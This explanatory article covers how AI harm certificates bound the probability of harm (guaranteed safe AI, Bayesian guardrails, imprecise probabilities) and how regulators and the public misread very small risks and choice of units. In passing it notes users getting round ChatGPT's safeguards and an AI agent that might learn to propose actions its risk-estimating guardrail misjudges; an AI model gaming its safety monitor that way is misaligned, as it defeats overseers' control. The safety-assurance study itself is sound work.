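# Communicating tiny and imprecise harm probabilities to regulators and the public

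## What does an AI harm certificate claim?

A harm certificate is a checkable statement that an AI system's probability of causing a specified harm is at most a stated number, given stated assumptions. The number would usually be tiny, such as one in a million per year, and it would come from a calculation, because nobody can run a system long enough to measure such a low rate. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators already have to pass similar, exceptionally strict certification. A developer who submits a probabilistic safety assessment must list the assumptions behind the claim that the design meets the required level of risk, so that a regulator can challenge them.

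Most people who would act on an AI harm certificate will not have done the calculation behind it. They are regulators deciding on a licence and members of the public who live near whatever the system controls. Risk communication, the study of how people understand statements about danger, covers how these readers interpret a very small number, a range, or the words "at most". To test whether readers understand a certificate correctly, researchers first need to know what it claims.

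### Three parts and a guarantee

The best-developed proposal to equip AI systems with such certificates is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. It argues that when developers test a model by trying to make it misbehave, failing to find bad behaviour proves little. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

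Counting failures in ordinary use gives a firmer result, but it is slow. According to the paper, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on the same kind of road. Even that is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first million without a failure. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence needs about three million failure-free miles. By the same arithmetic, showing a rate of one in a million per plant per year would take some three million accident-free plant-years, so a certificate with a number that small has to rest on a model.

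Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Given a current state and an action, it returns the possible next states and their probabilities. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier works out how well the system meets the specification inside the world model, and produces a certificate that an outsider can audit. In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions). The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the limits of that range, ideally by collective deliberation.

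The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, whatever its input, as long as the world behaves as modelled. It may instead be a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, meaning that the true probability within the model never exceeds the stated figure. The authors also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate of an upper bound that approaches the right value as computing time grows. On their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, a sound bound is level 9 and a method that converges only in the limit is level 6. They ask for level 8 or higher where the guarantee has to be strong. A certificate could state "at most 1 in a million" at either level, but at level 6 the figure might still be too low when it is published.

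World models vary in quality as well. Engineers can model valves and pressures closely, but nobody has an accurate model of what a tired shift worker will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should check the specification against each one. The probability of harm can then differ from one behaviour to another, so it has no single value.

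### One accident, three probabilities

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. If two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities, so a fair die has a probability of 1/6 of showing a six and 1/3 of showing a five or a six. Sometimes the evidence does not fix a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn of ninety marbles, thirty red and sixty blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue depends on the mixture and ranges from 0, if no marbles are blue, to 2/3, if all sixty are.

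A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all kept because the evidence does not single one out. For the urn, it contains 61 distributions, one for each possible mixture. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each member holds a definite opinion. The upper probability of an event is its highest probability under any distribution in the set, and the lower probability is its lowest, so blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. An imprecise probability is a probability stated as such a range, with no preferred value inside it.

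In an invented example, an AI system runs chemical plants: it sets temperatures, opens valves and schedules repairs. The harm is an accident that kills ten or more people. Engineers have built three world models, and the plants' records do not show which is right. The models put the probability of the accident at 2 in a billion, 4 in 100 million and 1 in a million per plant per year. The lower probability is therefore 2 in a billion, and the upper probability is 1 in a million, which is 500 times as high. The certificate reads "at most 1 in a million per plant per year".

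It uses the upper probability because, if any one of the three models is correct, the true chance cannot be higher. But the upper probability doesn't show how the models' estimates are spread. A set with a hundred models near 2 in a billion and one outlier at 1 in a million would lead to the same certificate.

### How a cautious theory gives a bound

When an upper probability comes from an unweighted list of models, anyone can push it as high as they like by adding an extreme model, or lower it by removing an inconvenient one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses data to set the weight of each model.

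They ask the reader to imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world that fits the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The average of the members' forecasts of harm may be lower than the true probability, but the highest forecast is sure to be at least as high. In practice some theories are more credible than others, so the method considers both how plausible a theory is and how much harm it predicts. Each theory (a "world model" in their vocabulary) starts with a prior weight. As observations arrive, a computer multiplies that weight by the probability the theory gave to those observations, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one, which gives each theory's posterior weight. The method then multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm. The theory with the largest product is called the cautious theory,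 and its probability of harm serves as the bound.

Suppose the plants' records leave posterior weights of 90 per cent on the mildest of the three models, 9 per cent on the middle one and 1 per cent on the most pessimistic. Multiplying each weight by its model's harm probability gives 1.8, 3.6 and 10 in a billion. The pessimistic model has the largest product, so the bound is its harm probability, 1 in a million. The weighted average of the three models is about 15 in a billion, some 65 times lower. More data could change which model sets the bound. If the pessimistic model's weight fell to 0.1 per cent, its product would drop to 1 in a billion, the middle model would have the largest product, and the bound would be 4 in 100 million.

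Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound holds after enough data if the observations are independent and all come from one unchanging source. The true probability of harm is then no higher than the cautious theory's, but they do not derive how much data is enough. A system whose actions change its surroundings does not meet these conditions. For that case, they instead rank the theories by posterior weight, keep each one whose weight is at least a chosen fraction of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it, and take the highest probability of harm among those kept.

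The bound depends heavily on the choice of fraction. At 0.5 per cent, all three plant models survive and the bound is 1 in a million. At 5 per cent, the pessimistic model drops out and the bound falls to 4 in 100 million, which sounds 25 times safer even though the plants behave the same. Under the theorem, the rule can fail with a probability that depends on the fraction and on the prior weight of the true theory. If the three models began with equal priors, that probability is up to about 1.5 per cent when the fraction is 0.5 per cent and up to about 15 per cent when it is 5 per cent. So the figure of 4 in 100 million could come from a method that the theorem guarantees to work only about 85 per cent of the time. The theorem also requires the true theory to be on the list at the start, so it does not cover a case where every model is wrong.

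The researchers tested the safety rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which "exploded" and ended the game whenever a payout went over a threshold. A game lasted at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each rule. When the fraction was close to 0, the second rule forbade almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. When the fraction was close to 1, the rule forbade hardly anything, explosions were frequent, and the rule usually underestimated the risk of arms with a real explosion chance of one half. The simulation was small enough for the researchers to do the Bayesian calculation exactly. Harm was also common in it, so the results are no evidence that the method is accurate for harms with a one-in-a-million chance.

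The bound in this scheme applies to a single action, which the system may take only if the bound is below a threshold. A plant-year is a different unit, and the risk accumulated over many actions can be much higher than the risk of one. In the researchers' example, a 10 per cent chance of explosion on each pull gives about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion within 25 pulls.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful that safety could improve with computing power, the same resource that makes AI systems more dangerous, because more of it brings the estimated weights closer to the true ones. But he also notes that the estimator would be a neural network with errors of its own, and an AI agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network estimates incorrectly.

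### The sentence taken apart

Written out in full, the certificate for the invented plants is this:

> Given these three world models, the probability that an accident at a plant run by this AI system kills ten or more people is at most 1 in a million per plant per year.

| Part | Words in the certificate | What a reader could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "an accident … kills ten or more people" | Taking the number to cover all accidents, including one that kills nine |
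| System | "a plant run by this AI system" | Carrying the number over to next year's version of the software |
| Unit | "per plant per year" | Dropping it, and reading the chance for one plant as the chance for all of them |
| Bound | "at most" | Treating the upper limit as the best estimate |
| Assumptions | "given these three world models" | Skipping the clause, and reading a result about models as a fact about the plant |

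A certificate can count harm in two ways. The invented certificate counts every such accident at a plant while the system is in charge. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) gives a different example of a specification, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. If a plant has an accident probability of 5 in a million per year under its old control software and 5.5 in a million under the AI system, the increase is 0.5 in a million. The system would therefore meet a relative bound of 1 in a million, although people living nearby would face a total risk more than five times that number. Both kinds of bound are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "at most 1 in a million" cannot tell which one is meant.

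### Whether any system has one

As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have published a harm certificate for a deployed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Developers instead issue judgments such as the capability level a model has reached. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares quantitative risk bounds with the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The groundwork still looks unfinished. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out an agenda of open questions about what rigorous quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI should look like in practice.

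The public programme closest to the idea, which Ammann directs at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has changed course. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed deploying an AI system only if, under every plausible starting condition, the chance of an unsafe course of events is no more than a set percentage. The hope was for wide agreement that powerful AI should be released only through a verified "gatekeeper" of this kind. By May 2026 Ammann judged timely international agreement on that less likely, and the programme, which runs to the end of 2027, had turned to tools for formal verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes the goal as quantitative guarantees for the code, control systems and models that AI produces, with cybersecurity as the main test area. A guarantee about software that an AI wrote is much easier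 to obtain than one about everything the AI might do.

Narrower relatives of the certificate exist. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes sound upper bounds on the probability that an AI agent breaks a written security policy when the checks on it, such as detectors of personal data, are fallible. The bounds hold however the checks' failures are related. If two detectors each miss one leak in a hundred and their misses are independent, both will miss the same leak once in 10,000 times. If they tend to miss the same leaks, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred, and a sound bound has to allow for that. The paper tests the method on standard benchmarks for agents that use a command line or call software tools. The method bounds the probability of breaking a written rule, which is much easier to define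 than an accident that kills ten people.

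## How do people misread a chance of one in a million?

The certificate for the invented plants gives a figure of at most 1 in a million per plant per year. If the figure were at most 1 in 100,000 instead, the plants could be ten times as dangerous and readers should be more worried, but experiments with very small numbers suggest that most readers wouldn't be.

### Ten times safer, same reaction

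Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether lay people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when the probability of a serious accident was shown beside other risks, such as death in a car accident. One measure was how much people would pay for insurance. Each person saw only one accident probability, which was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports that the average premium did not differ between these levels, although the largest risk was a hundred times the smallest. Premiums were also roughly equal across three higher risks, 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

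People who offer the same premium for different risks may still have noticed the probabilities. For a loss of £200,000, a premium that just covers the expected loss would be £2 at 1 in 100,000, 20p at 1 in a million and 2p at 1 in 10 million, and few people would bother to decide between 20p and 2p. The result for the larger risks is harder to explain this way, because the matching premiums for the same loss are about £308 at 1 in 650 and £3 at 1 in 68,000, a difference most households would care about.

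Sunstein attributes the failure partly to the study's design. Most educated people know that 1 in 100,000 is a larger risk than 1 in a million, but someone who sees only one of these figures has nothing to compare it with and thinks of it as small. The psychologist Christopher Hsee uses the term "evaluability" for this effect, in which some quantities mean little to people until they see a second one.

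Even when people can compare probabilities side by side, their answers often don't reflect the difference. Sunstein describes an early survey on fatal risks in which over 40 per cent of respondents would pay the same amount to reduce a risk despite a large change in its probability. In a later survey, people would pay only 20 per cent more to cut their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, though the first cut is three times as large. In a study of hazardous waste, the amount people offered fell as the reduction in risk grew. These were all survey answers, not real payments. People may respond more to probability in actual markets, and Sunstein notes that car prices track differences in the chance of serious harm.

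In the chemical-plant experiments, it took a fair amount of context to restore people's sensitivity to differences in probability. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman concluded that people need comparison scenarios placed along the probability scale, so that they can draw on feelings about risk that they already have. A year of ordinary driving, for example, could be shown at its own position on the scale, so that the unfamiliar risk falls between situations the reader has some feeling for. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001) similarly suggest in *High Stakes Decision Making* that someone who gets little from "0.000001" may understand it better alongside a familiar event such as a car accident, or as a count of cases. However, people can resent such comparisons even when the arithmetic is right.

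### Ignored or exaggerated

Readers can round a very small probability down to zero, or they can make the opposite error and give it far more weight than it deserves.

The second error has a well-known mathematical description. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed from experiments on gambles, first converts the probability into a decision weight, which measures how strongly the stated chance influences the choice. The function that does this is the probability weighting function. People overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones, as *Exaggerated Risk*, a psychology paper on precautionary decisions, summarises the finding. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the weight of a probability p is

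w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is a number estimated from people's choices, about 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With γ at 0.69, a 50 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 45 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance gets about 4 per cent. Carried down to one in a million, the formula gives a weight of about 1 in 14,000, some 72 times the stated chance. It also squeezes differences together, because each time the probability falls by a factor of ten the weight falls only by a factor of about five.

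Even so, a fivefold fall is much larger than any seen in the insurance premiums, so the curve does not account for them. There is also little reason to trust the curve for such small probabilities, since the smallest in the 1992 gambles was 1 per cent. In their first paper on prospect theory, in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky already expected the curve to be irregular close to zero, where people either ignore an unlikely event or overweight it. The gambles may also understate how much people exaggerate risks. In the experiments in *Exaggerated Risk*, people deciding whether to take precautions such as buying insurance overweighted moderately large probabilities as well as small ones.

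McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) found both errors in a laboratory experiment on insurance against unlikely losses. Many participants bid nothing. According to Sunstein, the responses fell into two clusters, with people treating the risk as zero below some threshold and paying far more than the expected loss above it. An average hides this split. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids £40, the average is £20, which nobody bid. The flat averages in the chemical-plant research may hide a similar mixture, in which case it would be too simple to say that people can't tell the numbers apart.

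Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found the same split, with many people unwilling to pay anything for insurance and many others willing to pay surprisingly large amounts. They also gave some participants an exact probability and others an ambiguous one. Ambiguity reduced the share who would pay nothing and raised what the others offered. Multiplying an ambiguous probability of loss by a thousand had almost no effect on how much people would pay. Worry mattered much more than people's own estimates of the probability. A harm certificate with a bound of "at most 1 in a million" doesn't give an exact chance either, so readers who notice this may react like the participants given an ambiguous probability.

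Sunstein attributes results of this kind to strong emotion, which draws attention to the outcome and away from its likelihood. He calls this probability neglect. His main evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. When it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The people facing the shock overpaid at 1 per cent and hardly responded to a chance 99 times as high. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* makes the related claim that people may value eliminating two dreaded risks almost equally, even when one is 20 or more times as likely as the other.

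Two cases with similar numbers show how far apart reactions can be. In one study, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of being killed in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, which is 1 in 4 million. Israeli bus passengers faced a risk about as small in the early 2000s. LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide to Kahneman's book, gives 236 deaths in 23 bus bombings between 2001 and 2004, against 1.3 million riders a day. That comes to somewhere between 1 in 6 million and 1 in 8 million per rider per day, depending on whether the period covers three years or four. People avoided the buses as much as they could. (The seat-belt answers probably also depend on the small unit, a single trip.)

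A deadly accident at one of the invented plants is more like the bus bombing than the car journey, but residents nearby may not overreact to the risk. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues cite research on communities that were candidate sites for nuclear waste, where many residents tended to dismiss the risk as negligible. Official reassurance doesn't reliably reduce concern. Sunstein cites two 1994 studies in which discussing a low-probability risk raised people's concern, even when most of the discussion consisted of apparently trustworthy assurances that the risk was tiny.

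People will pay much more to reduce a risk from 0.01 to zero than from 0.04 to 0.03, although each step removes the same amount of risk. Sunstein connects this certainty effect with a habit of sorting situations into "safe" and "unsafe". People would thus respond much more favorably to a developer's proof that a system never breaks its specification than to a bound of 1 in a million, though both depend on the world model.

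### The same chance in different notation

A chance of one in a million can also be written as 0.0001 per cent, 0.000001 or 10 in 10 million. Readers treat these forms differently, even though they are mathematically equal.

Denes-Raj and colleagues found in three experiments that people judge a low-probability event as less likely when its chance is given as a ratio of small numbers, such as 1 in 20, than as a ratio of large ones, such as 10 in 200. Kahneman calls the underlying habit denominator neglect, meaning that people attend to the number of bad (or winning) cases and too little to the total. In his example, people win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns. One urn has 1 red marble out of 10, and the other has 8 out of 100. The first offers a 10 per cent chance and the second 8 per cent, yet 30 to 40 per cent of students choose the second, according to LitCharts.

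People tend to judge a chance written as "1 in 1,000" as larger than the same chance in other notation, such as a percentage. This 1-in-X effect runs against the evidence above, which suggests that "1 in 1,000,000" ought to be the least alarming way to write the number as a ratio, because its numerator is as small as possible. Pighin and colleagues described the effect in 2011 for medical probabilities, and Sirota and colleagues found a smaller effect when they re-estimated it in 2014. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues advise against "1 in x" formats for every task in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide to good practice by fourteen researchers who study how to inform patients. They see strong evidence that these formats are harder to understand and raise perceived risk. Part of the difficulty is that the denominator changes from one risk to the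 next. A patient comparing 1 in 50 with 1 in 100 has to remember that the bigger number means the smaller danger, a step that isn't needed when comparing 2 in 100 with 1 in 100.

The two effects may well coexist. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports four online surveys of 5,520 people in the UK, supported by interviews, on how best to tell someone their chance of dying if they caught the virus. Of the formats tested, a percentage produced the lowest perceived risk, followed by "x in 100", "x in 1000" and then "1 in x", which produced the highest. Denominator neglect predicts the increase from "x in 100" to "x in 1000" but not the increase from there to "1 in x", so something about the figure 1 seems to matter in its own right. Perhaps "1 in x" makes readers think of one person, possibly themselves, while a percentage does not, but the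 ordering alone isn't enough to confirm this.

The effects were generally small, but Freeman and colleagues consider them worth acting on because they add up when a communicator reaches a whole population. They recommend relying mainly on percentages and adding the expected number of cases out of 10,000, which pairs a format that makes the risk seem lower with one that makes it seem higher. Trevena and colleagues had concluded that giving both a frequency and a percentage adds no advantage. The disagreement seems smaller given the groups' different aims, since Freeman's group wanted to balance two opposing impressions, which can be useful even if it doesn't help people understand the number.

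Interviews in the same project help explain why people like percentages. Of the 14 participants whose comments on frequencies the team counted, seven found frequencies hard to understand, and one of them complained about a chart, "It's just all zeros everywhere!" Three said they had to convert the frequency back into a percentage to make sense of it.

A developer could also reverse the number and describe the plants as 99.9999 per cent safe. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues recount an experiment that suggests how people would respond. One group rated the value of airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives for certain, and other groups rated equipment that would save some percentage of the 150, between 85 and 98. Nobody saw the options side by side. The groups offered more than 90 per cent of the lives gave higher ratings than the group offered all of them, apparently because 98 per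 cent sounds like success, whereas 150 lives is hard to judge without a comparison. A certificate that described the plants as "99.9999 per cent safe" would benefit from the same effect, and a regulator should probably refuse it for that reason.

### Below 1 in 10,000

The smallest risk that Freeman and colleagues tested was 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent. One in a million is a hundred times smaller, and advice on formats is harder to follow for risks that small. Trevena and colleagues recommend small denominators such as 100, which people understand and remember better than 10,000, but one in a million can't be written as a whole number of cases out of either. As a percentage it is 0.0001, and a reader or typist who drops one zero makes the risk ten times larger. Researchers disagree about whether percentages below 1 are harder to understand or only awkward to calculate with, and Trevena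 and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. If that is right, these percentages are less of a problem for readers who only need to take in the number than for those who must compare it with a limit in another notation.

As risks shrink, pictures become impractical sooner than numbers do. The usual aid is an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones coloured in, and showing one in a million would take a million figures. On a 10-centimetre line drawn to scale from 0 to 1 in 10,000, one in a million sits one millimetre from the zero end. If the line extends to 1 in 5, the top of Freeman's range, that distance shrinks to half a thousandth of a millimetre. A logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the risk by ten, would fit the whole range. But 21 of the 29 people Freeman's team interviewed about such a scale, including some health professionals, found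 it confusing or thought it misrepresented the risks. One objected that a 12 per cent risk "has been manipulated to look higher!"

This is a problem for the comparison scenarios that worked in the chemical-plant experiments. They need a scale, and one that runs from everyday driving down to one in a million has to be logarithmic or its bottom end will be invisible. Replacing the scale with a rank, such as "safer than 75 per cent of other plants", would again lead some people to misread the risk. In the interviews, 3 of 8 people mistook ranks of this kind for absolute risks, reading "75% of people have a higher risk than you" as a 75 per cent chance of dying.

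The experiments that test risks of one in a million and below mostly measure how people react to a risk, not how its notation changes their reaction. The insurance premiums at 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million and the seat-belt answers at 1 in 4 million show that readers are insensitive at that scale. They do not show whether "1 in 1,000,000" still looks larger than "0.0001 per cent", or whether either looks larger than "0.000001". A gap that was small at 1 in 10,000 might widen at lower probabilities, or it might vanish if readers take both versions to mean "practically never".

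### Officials and experts

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public or students, and there is little direct evidence on whether licensing officers would do better. Freeman and colleagues interviewed seven family doctors and learned something about how professionals want to discuss risks with patients, but not how accurately they interpret risks themselves. The nearest thing to a test on decision-makers is an experiment by Huber and colleagues on hypothetical risky management decisions, described by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues. Only 22 per cent of the participants asked for information about probabilities. In another group, who were given precise probabilities without asking, fewer than 20 per cent mentioned the word "probability" while thinking aloud. These participants were only playing managers, though, and someone whose job is to check a certificate can hardly overlook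 the number on it.

History gives some reason to doubt that expertise is enough to prevent these misreadings. Before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, chemical firms estimated the chance of such an accident as so low that, as Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues put it, it was not on their radar. People who knew the plants dismissed a small chance, much as some people do when they don't wear seat belts. Governments can make the opposite mistake. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, they overreact to small risks partly because they have to respond to frightened citizens and partly because of their own tendencies. Sunstein thinks experts usually attend to probability better than lay people, because they tend to think in numbers of deaths, but he also argues that regulatory agencies can neglect it and may be breaking the law when they do. American courts have struck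 down rules whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits. These arguments rest on cases, not on measurements of how officials read small numbers.

Regulators have two advantages over a resident holding a single certificate. Their files let them see many numbers together, which helps people tell small risks apart, though still too little. Their job also requires them to multiply a risk by the number of people exposed to it. An individual can sensibly treat a risk of 1 in 500,000 as zero. If 200 million people face the same risk, the expected number of victims is 400, and Sunstein points out that it deserves a good deal of attention from a regulator.

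## How much does the unit matter: per use, per year or across all installations?

The certificate for the invented plants covers one plant for one year. A regulator who licenses the software for 5,000 plants over ten years accepts 50,000 plant-years of risk. The chance of an accident at any of them in that time is far higher than 1 in a million, but it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 50,000 times 1 in a million, or 5 per cent.

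Simple addition always gives a safe upper limit. It counts a future with two accidents twice, so it may overshoot, but it never falls short, whatever links the accidents to each other. If the accidents are independent, meaning that an accident at one plant leaves the chances everywhere else unchanged, an exact formula is available. A plant gets through a year without an accident with probability 1 − p, so n plant-years all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one accident is

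1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in a million and n at 50,000, this comes to 4.9 per cent.

Both figures come from the most pessimistic of the three world models. The mildest model puts the chance at 2 in a billion per plant per year, which adds up to about 0.01 per cent over the same 50,000 plant-years. Simple addition gives these figures for other units, if the software takes one action a minute:

| What the number counts | Most pessimistic model | Mildest model |
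|---|---|---|
| One action by the software | 1 in 530 billion | 1 in 260 trillion |
| One plant for a year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| One plant for ten years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| All 5,000 plants for a year | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All 5,000 plants for ten years | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |

The danger of confusing units is greatest when two certificates give the same number. If Bengio and colleagues' guardrail scheme set a threshold of 1 in a million for each action and the software acted once a minute, the permitted risk for a single plant could add up to 53 per cent a year, even though the risk from each action would still be at most 1 in a million.

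### A flaw that every plant shares

All 5,000 plants run the same software, so it is doubtful that their accidents are independent. The table below compares three invented situations in which each plant has a 1 in a million chance of an accident per year. In the first, accidents are independent. In the second, there is a 1 per cent chance that the software contains a hidden defect. If it does, every plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, and if it doesn't, accidents never happen. In the third, there is a 1 in a million chance each year that a bad update causes an accident at every plant at once.

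| Situation | Chance of any accident in ten years | Average number of accidents, if there are any | Expected number of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 4.9% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hidden defect | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| Bad update | 0.001% | 5,000 | 0.05 |

The expected number is the average over many imagined repetitions of the ten years. It is the same in every row because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are connected. A shared flaw clusters the accidents, so most ten-year periods would see little or no harm and a few would be catastrophic. The chance of any accident is lowest in the bad-update row, but a bad update would kill at least 50,000 people.

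Once one plant has had an accident, the operators know that the hidden defect exists and that every other plant faces 100 times the certified risk. Engineers could have reported this risk from the start by treating the defective software as a separate world model, instead of averaging it in at 1 per cent. The upper probability would then have been 1 in 10,000 per plant per year.

### Choosing a convenient unit

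A developer who wants to report a small probability of harm can choose a small unit, such as a single use. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it places heavier duties on riskier systems. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that "probability" is ambiguous unless one specifies which event it refers to.

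A forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain could mean that it rained at some point on 40 per cent of similar past days. It could also mean that the forecaster expects rain for 40 per cent of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. Or it could mean that rain is certain and will fall on 40 per cent of the area.

The probability of harm from an AI system might mean the chance that a particular interaction causes harm, or the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. The yearly figure is much higher because it covers all users and all days. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious harm in 1 conversation in 100 million and holds a million conversations a day. The chance of at least one serious harm in a year is then about 97 per cent.

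Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which companies pick the interpretation that suits them. The Act leaves room for this because a company can exempt a system in a listed critical area, where systems normally count as high-risk, if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. A company could also assume that an event it has never observed has a probability of zero, which would reward it for collecting little data. This argument concerns incentives and doesn't show that companies have done these things. Since no interpretation is right for every purpose, Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several. For the invented plants, that would mean giving at least the figures for one plant-year and for the whole fleet.

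### How readers add up risk

In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether changing the unit would change people's minds. They estimated that 1 in 3.5 million American car trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1 per cent and that of at least one disabling injury about 33 per cent.

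The participants were 79 people, mostly students, recruited through a newspaper at the University of Oregon. One group saw the odds for a single trip and the other saw the odds for 40,000 trips. Only 4 of the 41 people in the single-trip group (10 per cent) thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39 per cent of the 40,000-trip group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54 per cent in the single-trip group and 78 per cent in the 40,000-trip group.

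The difference between the groups can't be attributed to the numbers alone, because each group also read a short argument. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". Slovic and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do, and they doubted that the new attitudes would last through years of safe driving. The claim that 90 per cent of people refuse to wear a belt at 1 in 4 million per trip looks like a loose retelling of this experiment. The 37 people who expected no change had not necessarily refused to wear a belt, since some may already have worn one.

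Slovic and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people can't worry about everything, so they ignore threats whose probability is close to zero. In their earlier experiment, a farm-management game, 73 per cent of players insured against a hazard with a 25 per cent chance and 33 per cent against one with a 0.2 per cent chance. Both policies cost $500, and players hit by the rarer hazard would have lost the farm. On this account, stating the risk over a longer period works because it raises the chance people see to a level at which they pay attention. Anyone who wants to cause alarm can use the same method. An opponent of the invented plants could quote the chance of at least one accident among all 5,000 over a century, which is 39 per cent under the pessimistic model if accidents are independent.

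Readers who see only the yearly figure have to work out the cumulative risk themselves, and most do it badly. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reviews several experiments. Shaklee and Fischhoff asked people about the chance of avoiding pregnancy over longer and longer periods of contraceptive use. Only half realised that it falls steadily, and many of those underestimated how fast. Doyle asked people how likely a natural hazard was to hit a house at least once over a longer period, given a 0.5 per cent chance each year. Sixteen per cent failed to see that the likelihood must rise with time. The most common method was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years, which gives 25 per cent over fifty years instead of the correct 22 per cent. Some people who used it got answers above 100 per cent.

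The serious mistake in a harm certificate is to assume that the yearly figure for one plant still applies after ten years, or to 5,000 plants. Multiplying that figure by the number of years or plants is not strictly correct, but the result is nearly exact when the risks are tiny. For the plants, multiplying gives 5 per cent, and the exact figure is 4.9 per cent.

McCloy and colleagues found that people judge cumulative risk better when they work through it in steps. In one of their problems, each of 1,000 villagers has a 30 per cent chance of an eye infection every year. After one year 700 have avoided infection, after two years 490, and after three years 343. Participants whose questions directed them to the people still unharmed got an average of 22 of 24 answers right, against about 15 for the other participants. Using percentages rather than counts of people made no reliable difference,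 although with only 37 participants in four groups the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The problems had three steps and large risks. A resident could not work through 50,000 plant-years this way and would need someone else to do the calculation.

### "Once in a million years"

Engineers often invert a yearly probability and state it as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. *Flood exposure and poverty in 188 countries* explains that a 100-year flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, which becomes about 10 per cent over a decade and 50 per cent over 68 years. Polatel (2026), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, observes that the public hears engineers' probabilities as schedules. Many people take "100-year flood" to mean one flood per century, with a long safe period afterwards.

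Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn (2018) tested this misreading in two experiments, described in the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*. They showed 243 students a diagram of flood levels at an imaginary creek. Some students saw the levels labelled with return periods, some with the percentage chance per year, and some with only the letters A, B and C. They told half of each group that a flood at the ten-year level had happened last year, and the other half that the last one had happened ten years ago.

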